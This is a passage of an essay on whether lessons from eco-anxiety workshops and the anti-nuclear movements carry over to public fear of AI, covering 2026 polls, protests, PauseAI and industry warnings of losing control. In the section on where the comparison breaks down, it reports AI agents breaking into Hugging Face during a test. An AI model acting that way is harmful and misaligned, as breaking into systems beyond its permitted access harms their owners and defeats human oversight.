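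Reviews of similar programs find the same lack of evidence. *A Scoping Review of Interventions for the Treatment of Eco-Anxiety* (Baudon and Jachens, 2021) covered 34 publications, of which only two evaluated a treatment, neither of them Macy's. In one of the two, half of the people in discussion groups called Carbon Conversations agreed that the groups had helped them face their worries. *Nature‐Based and Community‐Level Responses to Climate Distress in Young People* (Bhupati, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covered 11 studies. Ten relied on interviews, reflections and similar material, and only one used standard scales of distress and well-being. The reviewers call for studies that compare programs with something else.

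A larger sample does not solve this problem. Wamsler surveyed 868 people who took an online course based on Zen Buddhism, and about 60 percent reported more resilience and less climate anxiety. The survey did not include similar people who had not taken the course, so nobody can tell how many would have felt better anyway.

Slightly better evidence suggests that acting itself helps. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action* found that young people involved in environmental groups had better well-being a year later, and less distress and impairment from climate change. However, they chose to join, and the analysis of why it might help covered only 96 people.

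Controlled trials are possible in this field. *Mental health and psychosocial interventions in the context of climate change*, a 2024 review, describes a trial in Nigeria that compared depressed flood victims who received therapy with others on a waiting list. A trial of Macy's method could randomly assign volunteers to a workshop, an equally long meeting to plan a campaign, or a waiting list, and count the actions they took over the next six months. If hidden grief holds people back, the workshop group should do more than the planning group. If both groups do equally well, company and a plan are probably enough to get people to act.

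### Were most people hiding their grief?

The surveys of adults are also a problem for Macy's theory, because they found little sign of hidden despair in most people. She could reply that people who hide their grief from their families are unlikely to admit it to a pollster. She told Rowan about a woman who sat in public squares around the world with a sign reading "American willing to listen." Hundreds of people came to talk, some after waiting an hour. But there is no record of what the people who walked past felt, and they may have had nothing to say.

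The reply also treats hiding worry from other people and hiding it from oneself as the same thing. Someone who keeps quiet to protect her children knows she is worried, and an anonymous questionnaire should detect this. Most adults reported little worry. Some may have hidden the feeling even from themselves, but the surveys give no reason to believe that most did. Macy's account probably describes a minority who cared a great deal and felt alone with their concern.

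Sandman and Valenti noted that most participants in Interhelp workshops were already at least slightly active, and that the movement could hardly put the rest of society through half-day workshops. Participants could also feel empowered without influencing a government. Macy said that some had founded organizations or projects, but she gave no figures, and people who were already active might have founded them without the workshops.

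Her best defense is that a movement also has to keep the people it has. Some of Hamilton's interviewees came to the workshops because they were close to burning out, and the workshops helped them rest and then carry on. The freeze campaign could have used such help after 1983, even if the workshops recruited no one new.

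## What the nuclear record suggests about fear of AI

By late 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI worried them, but even the larger marches against it drew only hundreds of people, or perhaps a thousand. There was a similar gap between worry and action over nuclear weapons, and some AI campaigners hope to learn from the movements that narrowed it. How much they can learn depends on whether people respond to AI as they did to the bomb.

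### Opinion and protest in late 2026

In a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In a Quinnipiac University poll released the same month, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

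Worrying that AI could end humanity is a weaker position than believing it is likely to, and headlines tend to blur the two. One example is Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Of those 63 percentage points, 26 came from people who saw only a "moderate" risk, according to figures in SmarterArticles' anonymous essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that when the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters a more direct question around the start of June, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct.

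The September polls followed a burst of warnings from inside the industry that humans could lose control of AI, a danger the Doomsday Clock's 2026 statement did not mention. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

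Tens of thousands of people signed up with the campaign group PauseAI UK within days, according to the local newspaper report *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). SmarterArticles's claim that "nothing happened" in response is therefore too strong, though far fewer people protested in the streets.

| Date in 2026 | Protest | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | London, PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 |
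| September 17 | San Francisco, "Stop the AI Race" rally | About two dozen |
| November 21 | London, PauseAI UK | Hundreds |
| December 5 | London, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

The February figure comes from SmarterArticles, and the San Francisco one from the local television station KTVU (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). For November, the Turkish news agency Anadolu reported hundreds of marchers (*Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*). *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives the December figure and puts the November crowd at around 1,000.

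Even 1,000 people at an AI protest would be only about one Briton in 69,000, compared with one in 280 at the London antinuclear march of October 1983. But the AI protest movement is young. Two people took part in PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament was also small shortly before its great marches, with only a few thousand members.

### How often people think about it

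In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably end humanity but did not name it. About 2 percent believed this and did name it, which is 7 percent of the believers. Among everyone else, the share who named AI was between 5 and 6 percent, so believing in extinction made almost no difference to whether people considered AI a top issue. Rounding makes these small figures uncertain, but at least roughly nine in ten believers gave priority to other issues.

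The poll came before the September warnings, which may have changed this. SmarterArticles also cites a March Gallup survey in which AI was not among 16 national worries, but that is weak evidence because respondents could rate only the worries Gallup listed.

Hubinger's estimate may not have sounded as shocking as he expected. Spread evenly over ten years, it comes to just over 1 percent a year. The average estimate among adults in Pittsburgh in 1983 implied about the same yearly chance of nuclear war, and most adults at the time seldom worried about it. The surge in sign-ups after the warnings also fits the inattention theory, which predicts that a reminder will lead to some action for a while.

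### Whether people think they can prevent it

Pollsters do not seem to have asked whether anyone can prevent an AI catastrophe. The nearest evidence is about trust in government. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had hardly changed since 2023. According to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, Americans are anxious about AI but see its spread as almost inevitable.

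Someone may expect AI in every office and still think that laws can keep it safe, so expecting AI to spread is not the same as fatalism about a catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Many Americans therefore seem to want rules that they doubt their government can make work. Their position is close to that of adults in the 1980s who supported a nuclear freeze but did nothing to promote it.

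Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot that a 10 percent chance of extinction was "somewhat optimistic" without a pause, but he doesn't expect extinction, because he thinks people will see the danger and stop. Antinuclear activists also thought the disaster would be unsurvivable but preventable. The AI industry may even have survivalists. SmarterArticles reports that Coxon told the BBC some of his colleagues had looked at rural property.

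### One demand or many

PauseAI UK wants the government to stop companies from developing the next generation of AI. Miller says this is easier than what climate campaigners ask for, because nobody has to use less energy. People could also keep the chatbots they have, much as the freeze would have left existing warheads in place.

Pull the Plug, which helped to organize the February and December marches, has much broader aims. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* objects to misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work and damage to the environment, and asks for democratic oversight of AI. These concerns may appeal to more people than talk of extinction. Hayadan's *Dangers of the end of the world* describes a University of Zurich study of more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, who feared AI's present harms more than predicted catastrophes. Similarly,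 52 percent of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. The West German peace movement was also very broad, but its members shared one demand.

Support for a pause depends on what other answers a poll offers. In the POLITICO poll behind the 63 percent headline, 48 percent wanted to pause development and 31 percent wanted to carry on. When Quinnipiac also offered "slow down," 47 percent chose it and 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. "Slow down" is more popular, but it is a poor campaign demand because any company can claim to have met it.

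The freeze also had an advantage over a national pause because it would have applied equally to both superpowers. Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, a petition to the US Senate, asks for an American ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first, and for a push for a worldwide ban as well. Critics can object that China would go ahead, as critics of unilateral disarmament said of the Soviet Union. A mutual pause would answer that objection, but governments would need a way to check that nobody was secretly training a forbidden system.

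### Who could recruit

Churches and unions brought people who would never have gone alone to antinuclear rallies. Similar organizations have begun to take positions on AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of the technology, and its backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI. But endorsing a declaration requires little of an organization's members, and it would matter more if teachers' locals and congregations hired buses to take them to rallies.

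The sign-ups in Britain show how much this kind of recruiting could add. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 people, at most one in 20 of them marched in November, even if the higher crowd estimate is right and every marcher had signed up. In the Dutch community that Klandermans and Oegema studied in 1983, about one in 18 opponents of the missiles went to The Hague. The ratios are similar, but the Dutch opponents had only told an interviewer what they thought, whereas PauseAI's supporters had already signed up. However, many of PauseAI's supporters may live far from London.

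### Whether politics is open

In Meyer's theory, protest grows when experts and politicians disagree and the losers appeal to the public. In 2023 there was little sign of this happening over AI. In the discussion of *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its author conceded that a pause had few supporters among political elites, and thought protest could do more to raise public awareness than to bring about a pause.

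By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for deliberately pacing the growth of AI's abilities, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a law to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development. In Britain, Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state, had said the government needed to heed the warnings. President Trump, however, said he had no concerns about extinction and worried about losing to China, SmarterArticles reports. In early December, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three other major proposals in Congress that would each let the government block dangerous models. None had become law.

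A movement can grow under a hostile president, as the freeze campaign did under Reagan. The leaders of AI companies may be less useful allies than they appear, because 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in them. In its statement *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future accepts their warning but not their claim to regulate themselves. Care2's petition *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, which has more than 29,000 signatures, makes much the same argument for a binding federal law.

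The growing gap between liberals and conservatives could do more harm. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. But AI campaigners could still win broad support, as the nuclear freeze campaign did, since 54 percent of Republicans think AI is developing too fast and 39 percent of all adults trust neither party to handle it.

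Opponents of AI have had their clearest victories over data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI companies need. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states on November 3, and opponents won nearly all of them. In a March poll described in The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), 65 percent opposed an AI data center in their community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. The ballot results are therefore not evidence that belief in AI doom moved people to vote. They look more like the West German protests against the Brokdorf power plant, where people also had a local project they could hope to stop.

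Such victories may not reduce the larger danger. Some critics complain that the antinuclear movements mostly stopped power plants, which could have limited global warming, because plants were easier to stop than missiles. Likewise, a town that turns away a data center may save its water without slowing AI if the company builds elsewhere.

### Does expecting an AI disaster make people act?

There appears to be no study of whether people who expect an AI catastrophe do more about it than others, or feel more helpless. The closest is the study of beliefs about the end of the world that Petrova describes. Matthew Billet and his colleagues randomly assigned 1,409 American adults to consider one of five kinds of global risk, so only about 280 considered technological risks such as unregulated AI. Across all five kinds, people who thought the end was near saw the risk as more severe and were more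 willing to support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget on the problem.

People who felt they had some influence over the end of the world were also more willing to accept drastic government action, according to UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse now*. Both results count against the idea that believing in doom generally makes people resigned. But they are only correlations, and supporting martial law in a questionnaire is very different from joining a campaign. The beliefs were also about the end of the world in general, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*.

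A talk can raise people's estimates of the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard about the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad. Their median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent. The audience was unusual, since AI researchers had given a median of 5 percent to a similar question in 2023. Like the doctors who described a bomb falling on Boston, the speaker addressed people who had chosen to come. Data on what they did over the next few months would be needed to show whether the higher estimate motivated them.

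The documentary *The AI Doc* offered a chance to repeat the research on *The Day After*, but nobody seems to have studied its audience. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival and opened on March 27, 2026. Tallerico's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* says the film ends by urging people to talk about AI and press those in power for safeguards. Techdirt's hostile review, *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, mentions an on-screen code directing viewers to a website. Some people also discussed the film together, for example at a well-attended campus screening described in Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026).

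Unlike *The Day After*, the film gave its viewers something to do. Researchers could test whether this matters by showing the film with its ending to some people and without it to others, then comparing how able each group felt to influence AI policy and what they did to influence it.

### Estimating what protest achieved

The forum post *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) estimates that protest raised the chance of Reagan's move toward a "nuclear freeze" by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the chance of the treaties that followed by 5 to 15 points. If Reagan had a 30 percent chance of changing course without protest, for example, the first estimate implies a 50 to 70 percent chance with it.

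Harrison says these are his guesses after two to four hours of research on each case, and he had taken part in AI protests. Historians who have spent years in the archives still disagree about Reagan, and Reagan opposed a freeze to the end. Harrison's lower figure for the treaties seems sensible, because they also depended on Gorbachev.

Harrison also looked for cases in which protest might have mattered, including campaigns against genetically modified crops and against experiments to cool the climate. A sample chosen this way can show whether people have ever refused a powerful technology, which was his original, narrower question, but not how often protest fails. Critics objected that none of these movements had faced companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars. That is a fair warning about corporate power, but the freeze campaign faced a military budget of hundreds of billions.

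Harrison's practical advice is more useful than his percentages. He thinks campaigns against a future catastrophe get more attention when they describe an injustice, such as a rich university imposing an experiment on an indigenous people. This resembles Sandman and Valenti's advice to appeal to anger. He also found that protest can have the most influence early in a technology's development, particularly in universities. He suggests that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s.

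### Where the comparison breaks down

AI has caused no disaster on the scale of Hiroshima. Harrison considers such "warning shots" important to the success of protest, and in 2023 he saw nothing comparable in AI. There have been smaller ones since. The campaign website *Do not accept* cites a Reuters report from August 2026 that about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test. Foot says that stories of this kind contributed to PauseAI's growth. But few people would find a hacked server as easy to picture as a ruined city or strontium-90 in a child's milk.

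Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments built the bomb. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and The Star reports that some of the industry's leaders have put tens of millions of dollars into electing politicians friendly to AI. But companies depend on customers, building permits and courts, so citizens can put pressure on them in ways they never could on a missile command.

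People also enjoy using AI. About one American in four uses a chatbot daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and in a 2025 survey that SmarterArticles cites, 85 percent of chatbot users found them at least somewhat helpful. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found both hope and worry. Nuclear warheads gave the citizens of the countries that owned them protection at most. AI campaigners therefore have to persuade people to limit something they use every day, though a pause on new systems would take less away from them than a ban on existing ones.

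The forecasts are also much shorter. Coxon gave two years as his worst case, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." The study of American high school seniors suggested that the nearness of a threat sways people more than its horror. If so, a short forecast may recruit people quickly, but it leaves them little time to act. Almost eight years passed between Forsberg's call for a freeze and the INF Treaty. If the two years pass without a disaster, campaigners will also have the same difficulty as C. P. Snow in explaining why their certainty was still worth listening to.

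Telling people that a technology is immensely powerful can make them want it, as the atomic scientists found when the public backed the hydrogen bomb. Trump responded to the September warnings by saying that America had to win. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the related charge that talk of extinction brings AI more hype and investment. It distinguishes whether hype and investment have grown from whether the warnings caused the growth. The second is much harder to establish, because investors had plenty of commercial reasons to spend. The public at least seems less eager for a race than in 1950. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was very or extremely important, but slightly fewer than half said this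 about competing with China.

The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman thinks such comparisons give false hope. In *The Coming Wave*, which Harrison discusses, he argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or printing, and that such technologies always spread eventually. He treats nuclear weapons as a possible exception because they are so hard to build. Harrison replies that restraint depends on who is developing a technology and why others want to stop it. By that standard, the development of AI by a few rich companies amid a rivalry between great powers is more like the arms race than the work of the lone inventors who made early electrical devices.

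Harrison is right about AI's developers today, but Suleyman's point will be stronger if advanced AI becomes cheap enough for many groups to build. Harrison's better argument is that even a short pause might be vital. Meyer writes that the antinuclear movements' efforts "worked, sometimes, somewhat, for a while," and that activists usually got much less than they asked for. An AI protest movement with a similar record might still gain time, which would be most valuable if researchers could use it to make the systems safe.
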